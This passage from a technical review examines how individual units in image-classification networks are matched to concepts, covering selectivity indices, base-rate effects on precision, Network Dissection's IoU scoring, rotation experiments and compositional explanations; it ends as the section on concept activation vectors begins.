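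Gale and colleagues also point out that only 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs are among the top 60 pictures, a hit rate of 5 per cent. The low rate is weak evidence against the unit, because no unit could fit more than 60 Monarchs into 60 places. It does show how little of the class the score of 0.98 covers. The other 1,182 Monarchs could have any activation below the cut-off, including zero, without changing that score. A better cut-off for measuring the hit rate would include 1,241 pictures, as many as there are Monarchs, so that a perfect detector could reach a hit rate of 1.

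Recall at perfect precision uses more of the class, and every unit scored poorly on it. The highest score was 0.08, for a Monarch unit in fc7 whose top-image precision was 0.97. At least one picture from another class activated that unit more strongly than 92 per cent of the Monarch pictures did. A single such picture can sharply lower the score, and with over 700,000 pictures from other classes there are many chances for one to appear. Some might even contain a Monarch, sitting on the object that gave the picture its label. But Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the test and allowed 5 per cent of the active pictures to come from other classes.

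High selectivity indices were common. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a top-image precision above 0.9. The unit with the highest index of all, 0.94, had only 11 images of the relevant class among the 100 that activated it most strongly.

The index is misleading mainly because many units are inactive on most pictures. Unit 1199 has zero activation on 596,734 of the 721,536 pictures, so μ₀ is close to zero. Almost any activity on the preferred class then gives a high index. Gale and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a unit responds to only one picture. Its index is 1, the same as for a unit that responds to every member of the class. In the opposite case, a unit has high activations on everything but slightly higher ones on one class. The pictures that activate it most all belong to that class, yet its index is 0.06.

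A unit can have a high index for one class and a similarly high index for another. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", although the most common class among the pictures that activated it most strongly was "orangutan". Across all fc7 units, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second-best.

### Asking people about synthesised images

Researchers can synthesise images that activate a unit instead of searching for photographs that do. Gale and colleagues used an image generator to make 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units, adjusting each image to activate the unit strongly while still looking realistic. Five or six volunteers looked at each unit's images, said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it.

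For each unit on which at least 80 per cent of volunteers said yes, Gale and colleagues compared the names the volunteers gave with two ImageNet classes. The first was the class of the photograph that activated the unit most, and the second was the class with the highest mean activation, which the selectivity index uses.

| Layer | Units | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Names matching the strongest photograph | Names matching the highest mean |
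|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Output | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

The output units show that the method can work, since training gives each of them a known class and the volunteers usually named it. For hidden units, the three sources often disagreed. The volunteers saw dogs in the images for unit 183 of conv5, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

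These results are better evidence of whether the methods agree than of what hidden units respond to. In conv5, the comparison of names involves only about 11 units. Volunteers were also told to answer no when the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the images for a clear "striped" unit would have counted as having nothing in common. Zhou and colleagues had accepted such themes, which may partly explain why about 60 per cent of their units passed and fewer than 5 per cent of these hidden units did.

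### Base rates

Gale and colleagues examined the cut-off that gives each unit its maximum informedness. Unit 1199 has a high maximum, 0.82, but they report that more than 99 per cent of the pictures above its cut-off show something other than a Monarch. For every unit in the study, at least 96 per cent of the pictures above the cut-off were outside the unit's class.

Much of this follows from how rare each class is. Powers gives precision as *h* / (*h* + *cf*), where *h* is the hit rate, *f* is the false positive rate and *c* is the number of pictures without the class label for every picture with it. In a dataset of 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, a unit that is active on 90 per cent of its class and 10 per cent of everything else is active on 900 pictures of its class and 99,900 others. About 99 per cent of the pictures it is active on therefore belong to other classes.

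The table shows how this unit's scores change as the number of equal-sized classes grows, if *h* and *f* stay the same.

| Classes | Precision | Informedness | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Base rates may also help explain why Agrawal and colleagues found a few good class units with 20 classes, while Gale and colleagues found none with 1,000.

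For unit 1199, there are about 580 other pictures for every Monarch. A positive cut-off can catch at most 94 per cent of the Monarchs, because the rest have zero activation. With an informedness of 0.82, the unit is therefore active on at most about 12 per cent of the other pictures, and at most about 98.7 per cent of the pictures that activate it are not Monarchs. The published figure of more than 99 per cent seems slightly too high. A unit can still distinguish its class from the rest quite well when nearly all the pictures that activate it belong to other classes.

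The accuracy score for the airplane unit, unit 150, has the same problem. The score of 85.6 per cent is the average of the unit's hit rate and its rate of staying inactive on other pictures, which corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. Airplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If both rates were 85.6 per cent, only about 1 per cent of the pictures that activate the unit would be airplanes. The accuracy would be the same if the unit were active on 71.2 per cent of the airplanes and on nothing else, but then every picture that activates it would be an airplane.

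One reply to Gale and colleagues is that a network can combine evidence from several units. Before any unit responds, the odds that a picture belongs to a given one of 1,000 equally common classes are 1 to 999. A response from a unit with a 90 per cent hit rate and a 10 per cent false positive rate multiplies the odds by 9, the ratio of those two rates. If four such units made their errors independently, responses from all four would raise the odds to 6,561 to 999, a probability of 87 per cent. Real units share inputs and are unlikely to be independent, so a network would probably need more of them. Still, a unit can help a network recognise Monarchs even if most of the pictures that activate it show something else.

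A precision score should be compared with the precision expected by chance. Gale and colleagues also examined units in two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, that another method had identified as bus detectors by comparing activations with outlined regions. They used 100,000 ImageNet pictures, of which 300 were buses. For the best of these units in VGG-16, 53 of the 100 pictures that activated it most were buses. A random choice of 100 would contain 0.3 buses on average, so this is far above chance, though Gale and colleagues count it as poor because nearly half the pictures are wrong. Their criticism is much harder to answer for some of the other supposed bus detectors, which had no buses in their top 100.

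### What a detector should do

Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. The strictest definition would require a cut-off that separates every member of the class from everything else. They suggest a more moderate one, which requires some cut-off to give more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so that hit rate and precision are both above one half. Unit 1199 does not seem to meet this standard, and they consider a recall of 0.08 at perfect precision too low to call a unit an object detector.

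The moderate definition is reasonable for anyone who wants to read a unit's activity as a sign that the object is present, but how strict it is depends heavily on the dataset. If a unit has a hit rate of 0.9 and there are 1,000 classes of equal size, more than half of the pictures that activate it will be correct only if it is active on fewer than about 1 in 1,100 of the others. With two classes, it could be active on nearly 90 per cent of the pictures in the other class and still meet the definition. ImageNet's designers chose how many classes to include, and the share of photographs that show a Monarch is different outside the competition data. A claim that a unit detects something should therefore include the unit's hit rate, its false positive rate and the share of pictures that carry the label.

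A low hit rate can also mean that the unit detects something narrower than the label. Zhou and colleagues found six lamp units in the network trained on Places, each of which responded to a particular type of lamp. A perfect detector of one type would miss most pictures labelled "lamp". This explanation needs separate evidence, such as a label for the type of lamp, because otherwise it could apply to any unit that misses most of its class. Gale and colleagues conclude that unit 1199 responds to some unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

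The paper uses "false alarm rate" for two different quantities. In the methods, it is the share of pictures outside the class that exceed the cut-off, which is the false positive rate. In the results, it is the share of pictures above the cut-off that are outside the class, which is 1 minus precision. For unit 1199, the first is about 12 per cent and the second about 99 per cent. Both rates count the same errors, but a reader who applied the methods definition to the 99 per cent figure would think that the unit responds to almost everything.

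The same confusion occurs in weather forecasting between the false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), which meteorologists published to correct their own earlier paper, surveyed 26 articles that used the terms and found that 10 departed from the accepted definitions. It recommends that authors state how they calculate each figure.

### Finding the label that fits best

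Gale and colleagues mostly asked whether a unit detects one class well enough. A researcher describing a unit must instead choose among many labels that all fit to some degree. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this purpose.

Gale and colleagues treat the label as the truth and the unit as a classifier that predicts it, while Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activation as the truth and measure how well the label predicts it. One group's false positives are therefore the other's false negatives, and one group's precision is the other's recall.

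| Quantity | Name in Gale and colleagues | Name in Oikarinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active pictures that carry the label | Precision | Recall |
| Share of labelled pictures that activate the unit | Recall, hit rate or sensitivity | Precision |

"Recall" in the 2025 paper is therefore the same measure as Zhou and colleagues' top-image precision. Below, precision and hit rate keep their earlier meanings.

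Oikarinen and colleagues begin with an imaginary unit that responds to pets. The dataset has six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Precision | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal. The hit rate gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score, because the unit is active on all the dogs and all the cats. Only IoU scores "pet" above every other label.

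Two tests generalise the example. The missing-labels test removes the correct label from a random half of the pictures that have it, to imitate a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds the label to random pictures until about twice as many have it, to imitate a description that is too general. A sound score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues required the score to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of units.

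The tests covered units from vision and language models in eight settings, and simulated units that matched their labels perfectly. Five scores passed every test: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. Precision failed the extra-labels test because it did not fall for any of the real units. The hit rate fell in the missing-labels test for only 46 per cent of the real units. Plain accuracy, the share of all pictures on which the unit and the label agree, failed both tests. So did Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values.

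Because random changes to labels may not resemble the mistakes people make when they describe a unit, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real categories from WordNet. They replaced the random additions with broader categories and the random removals with narrower ones. Almost all the scores passed or failed as before.

### Why rare labels cause failures

Most of the failures occur because each label applies to few pictures, which also explains the 99 per cent in Gale and colleagues' results. When a label applied to more than a tenth of the pictures, every score except precision passed the extra-labels test on the simulated units. As the label became rarer, the scores that failed differed less and less between the right label and the wrong one.

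Suppose a dataset has a million pictures, 1,000 of which carry a label, and a unit's activation is 1 on those and 0 on the rest. The next table applies the two tests to the six scores defined earlier.

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-image precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
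| Informedness | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With half the labels missing, the unit is active on 500 pictures that now count as unlabelled. That equals the number of labelled pictures but is only 0.05 per cent of the 999,500 unlabelled ones. Informedness depends on that percentage, so it barely changes. F1 depends on the number of errors relative to the 500 correct responses, so it drops by a third. The correlation depends on both informedness and markedness, and it falls because markedness drops to one half.

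The class selectivity index does badly in both directions here. Doubling the number of labels lowers the unit's mean on labelled pictures to 0.5, but its mean on the others is still zero, so the index stays at 1. Oikarinen and colleagues did not include the index among their 18 scores, but they did test the plain difference between the two means, which failed the missing-labels test. Recall at perfect precision, also not among the 18, does well in this example, but a single picture can change it substantially, so it is risky to use on real units.

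Maximum informedness, which Gale and colleagues used, is thus a weak guide to the best label for a unit. The balanced accuracy that Bau and colleagues used for the airplane unit has the same weakness, because it is informedness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Oikarinen and colleagues tested balanced accuracy under the name "inverse balanced accuracy", and it failed the missing-labels test. In principle it still ranks the correct label first, at 1 against 0.99975 in the example above, but errors in a real unit or a real set of labels could easily erase such a small margin.

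Powers still has good reason to recommend informedness, because it does not depend on how common a label is and so allows a fair comparison of a unit's performance on datasets with different proportions of airplanes. For the same reason, a few hundred errors among a million pictures barely change it. F1 and correlation are better for choosing between a broad label and a narrow one on a single dataset, but comparing their values across datasets requires allowing for base rates.

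Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the two tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes both, but it changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations. It is the sum of the products of activations and labels, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. Adding 1 to every activation doesn't change which pictures activate the unit most, and the next layer could cancel the change by adjusting a constant. Yet when the researchers did this to a network trained on the CUB bird pictures, cosine similarity's score for picking out units' known labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04, where 1 is perfect. Correlation is unaffected because it subtracts the mean first. It was also the most reliable score on average across units whose correct labels were known in advance, many of them output units.

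Even the correlation can fail if researchers choose the pictures badly. A common shortcut is to fill half the sample with pictures that strongly activate the unit and choose the other half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this makes the correlation fail the extra-labels test, because strongly activating pictures are overrepresented. Researchers can correct for the uneven sampling, but often they do not.

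Researchers use such shortcuts to reduce labelling work. To measure top-image precision for a new description, people need to judge only a few dozen pictures per unit, whereas F1 or correlation also requires labels for pictures that do not activate the unit. This helps when crowd workers invent the descriptions, as they did for Zhou and colleagues. It saves little work with a dataset such as ImageNet, where every picture already has a class label and a program can compute the correlation over the whole set.

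## Matching units to annotated regions of images

A class label applies to a whole picture, so even a perfect score doesn't show which part of the picture a unit responds to. Annotated regions allow a stricter test, because researchers can check whether the high values in a convolutional unit's activation map fall inside an object's outline. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned this check into a procedure that automatically names the units of a whole layer.

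### Merging five datasets into Broden

The procedure needs annotations for many kinds of concept at once, so Bau and colleagues built Broden from five collections: ADE (scenes, objects and parts), Pascal-Context (objects), Pascal-Part (parts), OpenSurfaces (materials) and the Describable Textures Dataset. They then used a program to label every pixel with one of eleven colour names.

The same thing often has different labels in different collections. Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym and ignored words for position, so "left leg" and "right leg" both became "leg". They excluded 29 synonyms as too general, such as "machine" for "car", and dropped any label with fewer than 10 images.

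| Category | Labels | Average pictures per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The rows add up to 1,376 although Broden has 1,197 labels, presumably because some words appear in more than one category. Scene and texture labels cover whole pictures, so they are poorly suited to a test of location. A unit that is active on only a tenth of each kitchen picture cannot score above 0.1 for "kitchen", even if it is active in every kitchen picture and in no other pictures.

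### From an activation map to a name

For each unit, Network Dissection takes five steps:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the cut-off that the unit exceeds at 0.5 per cent of all map locations, taken over the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new positions with weighted averages of their neighbours. Pixels that reach the cut-off count as active.
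4. For each label, compute the IoU of the active pixels and the labelled pixels over the whole dataset.
5. Take the label with the highest result. If it exceeds 0.04, it becomes the unit's name and the unit counts as a detector.

Step 4 adds up the overlaps across pictures and divides by the sum of the unions. If M(x) is the set of active pixels in picture x and L(x) is the set of labelled ones, the IoU is Σ|M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ|M(x) ∪ L(x)|. Adding before dividing gives large regions more weight. Suppose a unit exactly covers a bus of 100 pixels in one picture and misses a bus of 9,900 pixels in another. Its IoU is 0.01, whereas averaging its scores on the two pictures would give 0.5. The sums leave out pictures that have no label of the same category, since the source collections were not all labelled for the same things.

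Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting the distinct labels assigned to its units, so ten units labelled "airplane" add one to the total. They give each unit only its best-matching label, which can hide part of its behaviour. In GoogLeNet, for example, one unit responds to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets.

### What a score of 0.04 requires

The fixed cut-off limits how high an IoU can go, so a score of 0.04 may not be as low as it looks. If a unit is active on a share *a* of the pixels and a label covers a share *c*, the highest possible IoU is the smaller share divided by the larger. If the two are unrelated, they overlap on a share *ac*, and the IoU is *ac* / (*a* + *c* − *ac*). With *a* at 0.5 per cent and *c* at 5 per cent, the maximum is 0.10 and the chance value is about 0.005.

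The last column of the table gives the share of the unit's active pixels that must carry the label for the IoU to reach 0.04.

| Pixels with the label | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Active pixels that must carry the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.0049 | Impossible |

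The threshold is therefore at least eight times the chance value for any one label, though the best of 1,197 chance matches would score higher than a typical one. The overlap needed to meet the threshold also varies widely with how common the label is. If a label covers a tenth of all pixels, four in five of the unit's active pixels must fall within it, whereas a unit can match a rare label with 95 per cent of its active pixels elsewhere.

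Some labels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04 with any unit. Even with the greatest possible overlap, a label must cover between 0.02 and 12.5 per cent of the pixels to reach it. The eleven colours share all the pixels, so each covers 9.1 per cent on average, which is close to the upper limit and gives a maximum IoU of 0.055. For the other categories these limits are approximate, because a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5 per cent of the pixels in the pictures that count towards a label.

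### How many units get names

Bau and colleagues applied the procedure to four network architectures, and Zhou and colleagues added a fifth, DenseNet, in the longer version of the study. Units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet received the most distinct labels, followed by those of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes in Places had more distinct labels than those trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a scene involves several objects. Colours and textures dominated the early layers, and objects and parts became more common in later ones.

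The training task also affected the names units received. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures, had many texture units but few object units. One trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour units, as expected, since its input had no colour.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues published counts for the VGG-16 scene classifier that contains unit 150, using a revised procedure. They replaced the human annotations with a segmentation model, a separate network that outlines objects, which supplied 1,825 labels. They counted a unit as active on its top 1 per cent of locations instead of 0.5 per cent. The table shows how many distinct labels matched units in two layers of 512 units each.

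| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 70 |
| conv5_3 (last) | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 | 93 |

More units than this have names, since several can share one.

Accuracy and the number of names do not always rise together. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent, but the number of names fell considerably. This is consistent with Morcos and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation lowers class selectivity. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more names with about the same accuracy, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new ones.

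To check the names Network Dissection gave to units in an AlexNet trained on Places, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers 15 pictures with a unit's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from people who had looked at the unit's top pictures, and others came from Network Dissection. The test covered only units for which workers had accepted a human description.

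| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human phrases accepted on a second test | Network Dissection names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In conv5, 71 per cent of 194 units is about 138, or 54 per cent of the layer. The automatic names were least reliable for textures. According to Zhou and colleagues, workers accepted 39 per cent of the automatic names for conv5 texture units, compared with 96 per cent of the human phrases. Elsewhere in the network, people described one unit as responding to horizontal lines, but its automatic name was "crosswalk".

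These ratings are useful because they do not depend on the IoU threshold. But the workers saw only the strongest responses, so the test has the same weakness as top-image precision.

### Mixing the units

With 1,197 labels to choose from, some label might fit almost anything. Bau and colleagues tested this possibility with a rotation experiment. A layer of 256 units gives each location in a picture 256 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Every other direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units, and the procedure can name a mixture as easily as a unit. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that random mixtures were just as interpretable as single units. If that were right, replacing the units with mixtures should leave the number of names about the same.

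Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 layer, which replaced each unit with a mixture of units but preserved all distances and angles. The number of distinct names fell by 80 per cent, and by less with smaller rotations.

Rotating units can remove a match to a label without losing information. Suppose unit A has an activation of 1 on dogs and 0 elsewhere, and unit B has an activation of 1 on grass and 0 elsewhere. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with 0.71A + 0.71B and 0.71B − 0.71A. The first mixture has the same activation on dogs and grass, so it matches neither label well. The second is still highest on grass, so only the dog label has lost its match. Subtracting 0.71 times the second mixture from 0.71 times the first gives back A.

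The next layer can undo a rotation, so accuracy need not change. If the network computes g(f(x)) and Q is the rotation, then g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)) for every picture x. This follows from algebra, but Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activations. They froze the early layers of an AlexNet and retrained the later ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9 per cent without the rotation and 51.7 per cent with it.

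The experiment is good evidence that the units' names are not just a product of a long list of labels, since the same list fitted the mixtures much less often. It does not show that the layer stores concepts only in single units, because the rotated layer carries the same information. It also does not show that single units are the best directions to examine, because a random mixture of 256 units is a weak baseline and a carefully chosen mixture might do better than single units.

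Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, found such mixtures by looking for a rotation after which only a few directions are strongly active at each location. Their method uses labels only at the end, to name the directions with Network Dissection's scoring. For the last layers of several popular networks, the new directions scored higher overall than the original units. The method also learns its own cut-offs instead of using the top 0.5 per cent, so the rotation may not account for the whole improvement.

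The effect of a random rotation also depends on the type of layer. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. Rotation reduced the share of units with names in an ordinary ResNet-50, as it had in AlexNet. It did not reduce the share in a ResNet-50 without the usual activation function at the end of each block, and it increased the share in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function there.

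Godfrey and colleagues' explanation concerns ReLU, the function that AlexNet and ResNet apply to each unit separately to replace negative values with zero. If units are mixed before a ReLU, a later layer cannot in general undo the mixing, because the ReLU has already discarded different values. A later layer can undo the change if the units were only reordered or multiplied by positive numbers. A ReLU therefore distinguishes single units from mixtures, and without one single units have no special status. Godfrey and colleagues offer this as a possible justification for studying single units, but only in layers with suitable activation functions. The 80 per cent drop is thus weak support for naming single units in networks of other designs.

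### Names made of several labels

A unit may respond to something that no single label covers. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended the procedure to formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. They applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier, with 1,105 labels from the ADE part of Broden. They could not search every formula, so they used a beam search that kept the ten best formulas at each step and tried adding one more label to each.

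Combining labels can change a unit's name considerably. Network Dissection calls unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three labels reaches 0.12, and one of ten labels reaches 0.17 by adding pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places while excluding football fields. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was just the single label that overlapped most.

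Averaged over all units, the best IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. This increase is less impressive than it looks, because a search that allows longer formulas still includes the short ones, so the best score cannot fall. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that adding length can raise IoU artificially.

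A label can easily enter a formula. Suppose a formula has an IoU of *s*, and a label that does not overlap it is added using OR. If the unit is active on *i* of the new label's pixels and inactive on *e*, the numerator grows by *i* and the denominator by *e*, so the score rises whenever *i*/*e* is greater than *s*. At an IoU of 0.05, the unit must be active on more than about 1 in 21 of the label's pixels. This is nearly ten times the unit's average rate of 1 in 200, but the label still improves the formula when the unit is inactive on 95 per cent of the label's area.

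A long formula therefore needs a separate judgement about whether its labels have anything in common. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and considered 69 per cent of the formulas meaningful. The units for the other 31 per cent were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas counted "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as meaningful, interpreting it as vertical rails, a concept Broden has no label for. Someone who hadn't seen the images could easily take that formula for a list of unrelated things.

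The search method also affects the result. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that finds the best formula under the usual restrictions. They found that when labels overlap, 10 to 40 per cent of the formulas from earlier beam searches were not the best. In those cases, the unit should get a different name even if the dataset, cut-off and scoring method stay the same.

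### Weaker activations

Network Dissection uses only the highest 0.5 per cent of each unit's activations. Zhou and colleagues tried other cut-offs and found that with looser ones, more units received general labels such as colours. For example, a unit that responded most strongly to paintings and another that responded most strongly to horses were both labelled "brown". Zhou and colleagues chose the strict cut-off because it reveals more specific preferences.

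Part of this change follows from the limits on IoU. When a unit is active on 4 per cent of the pixels instead of 0.5 per cent, the maximum IoU rises from 0.055 to 0.44 for an average colour, but falls from 1 to 0.125 for an object that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels. Loosening the cut-off therefore favours common labels, even if the unit does not respond selectively to them.

La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for the best three-label formula for each. They mainly studied the last layer of ResNet-18. The search often gave the weakest range formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". In untrained networks, it gave every range formulas of this kind, so they treat these as default labels that the search returns when activations are random.

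| Range | Mean IoU | Units with default labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The least informative formulas have the highest scores. If a formula covers half of all pixels, and a unit's activation falls in a given range on a third of all pixels, their IoU would be 0.25 by chance. An IoU of 0.09 in the strongest range can therefore be much better evidence than 0.27 in the weakest. Comparing scores between ranges makes sense only after allowing for chance.

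In the middle ranges, some units responded to broader versions of the same thing. One responded to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85 per cent of 128 units to be polysemantic over the full range, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31 per cent for the strongest activations. Their standard is demanding, since they count a unit as polysemantic unless the labels in all five formulas are related, and they describe the judgement as subjective. Still, a name based on the top 0.5 per cent of activations is clearly a poor guide to what a moderate activation means.

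### Freiesleben's objections

Freiesleben accepts that the rotation experiment shows more than random alignment, but finds Network Dissection's numbers unimpressive. Even the best examples have an IoU of only about 0.3, which he reads as a 30 per cent match between what people see and what the unit marks.

This reading is too harsh on units that find the right object but outline it badly. The procedure enlarges a coarse map, and Zhou and colleagues admit that the result can be a few pixels out of place. If an object is a square of 20 by 20 pixels and a unit marks a square of the same size 5 pixels too low and 5 too far right, the IoU is 0.39. The reading is also too harsh on unit 150, whose IoU for "airplane" is only 0.09 despite its high balanced accuracy on ImageNet's airplanes. Five of the 365 scene classes concern aviation. If the classes are equally large and airplanes fill a tenth of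 the pictures in those five and appear nowhere else, they cover 0.14 per cent of the pixels. A unit that is active on 1 per cent of the pixels could then have an IoU of at most 0.14.

But an IoU of 0.3 could also come from a unit that covers 30 per cent of the airplanes exactly and misses the rest.

Freiesleben also objects that the threshold of 0.04 is surprisingly low and unexplained. He is right that it needs a better defence. Bau and colleagues say that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. That supports comparisons between networks, but not the claim that a particular unit with an IoU of 0.05 detects bullrings. The threshold is not a uniform standard of detection, because it requires 5 per cent of the active pixels for one label and 81 per cent for another. Gale and colleagues report "bus" units with no buses among their top 100 pictures, so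 a name can fail badly on new images.

His claim that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the threshold is more doubtful. Mu and Andreas found that the best single label for a unit in ResNet-18 scores 0.059 on average, which is above the threshold of 0.04, though a few very high scores could have raised the mean. The larger ResNet-152 may look worse because Zhou and colleagues plot the number of distinct labels matched divided by the number of units. Freiesleben reports that about a quarter of Broden's labels match some unit, which is roughly 300 labels. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units, so the ratio would be about 15 per cent even if every unit matched a label.

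The unmatched labels are weak evidence against the smaller networks. Each unit receives one name, so AlexNet's 256 units could match at most 21 per cent of the 1,197 labels. ResNet-152 has enough units to match them all, so a shortage of units does not explain its unmatched labels, but many of the labels may simply be of little use for classifying scenes.

The objection most relevant to single units is that up to 37 units in ResNet are labelled "airplane". If each responds to a different kind of airplane, as Zhou and colleagues' six lamp units did with lamps, then none of them represents airplanes in general. If they all respond to the same airplanes, removing one may make little difference to the network, which ablation experiments could test. In either case, the units may represent the concept as a group. Zhou and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, which compares one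 unit at a time with one label and so cannot identify several units that represent a concept together.

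## Directions and units trained on annotated examples

Researchers look for concepts that several units represent as a group by training a linear probe, a classifier that takes all of a layer's activations as input. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the concept as present if the total exceeds a cut-off. The weights define a direction in activation space, and researchers often treat that direction as the network's representation of the concept.

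It matters even more for a trained probe than for an individual unit that the images separate a concept from what accompanies it. A unit's responses don't depend on the labels, so a close match between the two is somewhat surprising. But a probe's weights are learned from the labelled images, and training will use anything that distinguishes images with the label from the rest.

### Concepts spread over several units

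Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much a combination of units adds over a single unit. They mainly used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with Broden as the probe dataset. For each of 682 concepts with marked regions, they found the single filter whose active regions best overlapped the concept, and they trained a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer. They then compared the two on images not used in either step.

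In the first convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best filter for 91.6 per cent of the concepts, compared with 75.7 per cent in the last layer, conv5. When the task was only to decide whether a picture contained the concept, the conv5 figure was 88.1 per cent. Unlike the gain from Mu and Andreas's longer formulas, this gain is not automatic, because a combination that merely fits its training pictures will do badly on new ones. That seems to have happened in many of the failures, since 103 of the 133 concepts for which the conv5 combination did worse at this yes-or-no task had at most 20 positive training pictures.

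A few filters were often enough to pick out a concept. In conv5, overlap with the marked regions peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Many filters also helped pick out several concepts. Filter 66, for example, seems to respond to the torsos of grazing animals, and its activations overlap well with sheep, horses and cows.

The direction for a concept also depends on the task used to train it. Fong and Vedaldi compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When they trained the "dog" direction to mark the pixels of dogs, its nearest neighbours were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). When they trained it to detect whether a picture contained a dog, the nearest were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). This is probably because anything that tends to appear in the same pictures as dogs can help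 to classify a whole picture, while only what lies inside the marked region helps to mark the pixels.

### Concept activation vectors

Most researchers who use concept directions have only labels for whole pictures. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the usual method, which produces a concept activation vector (CAV):

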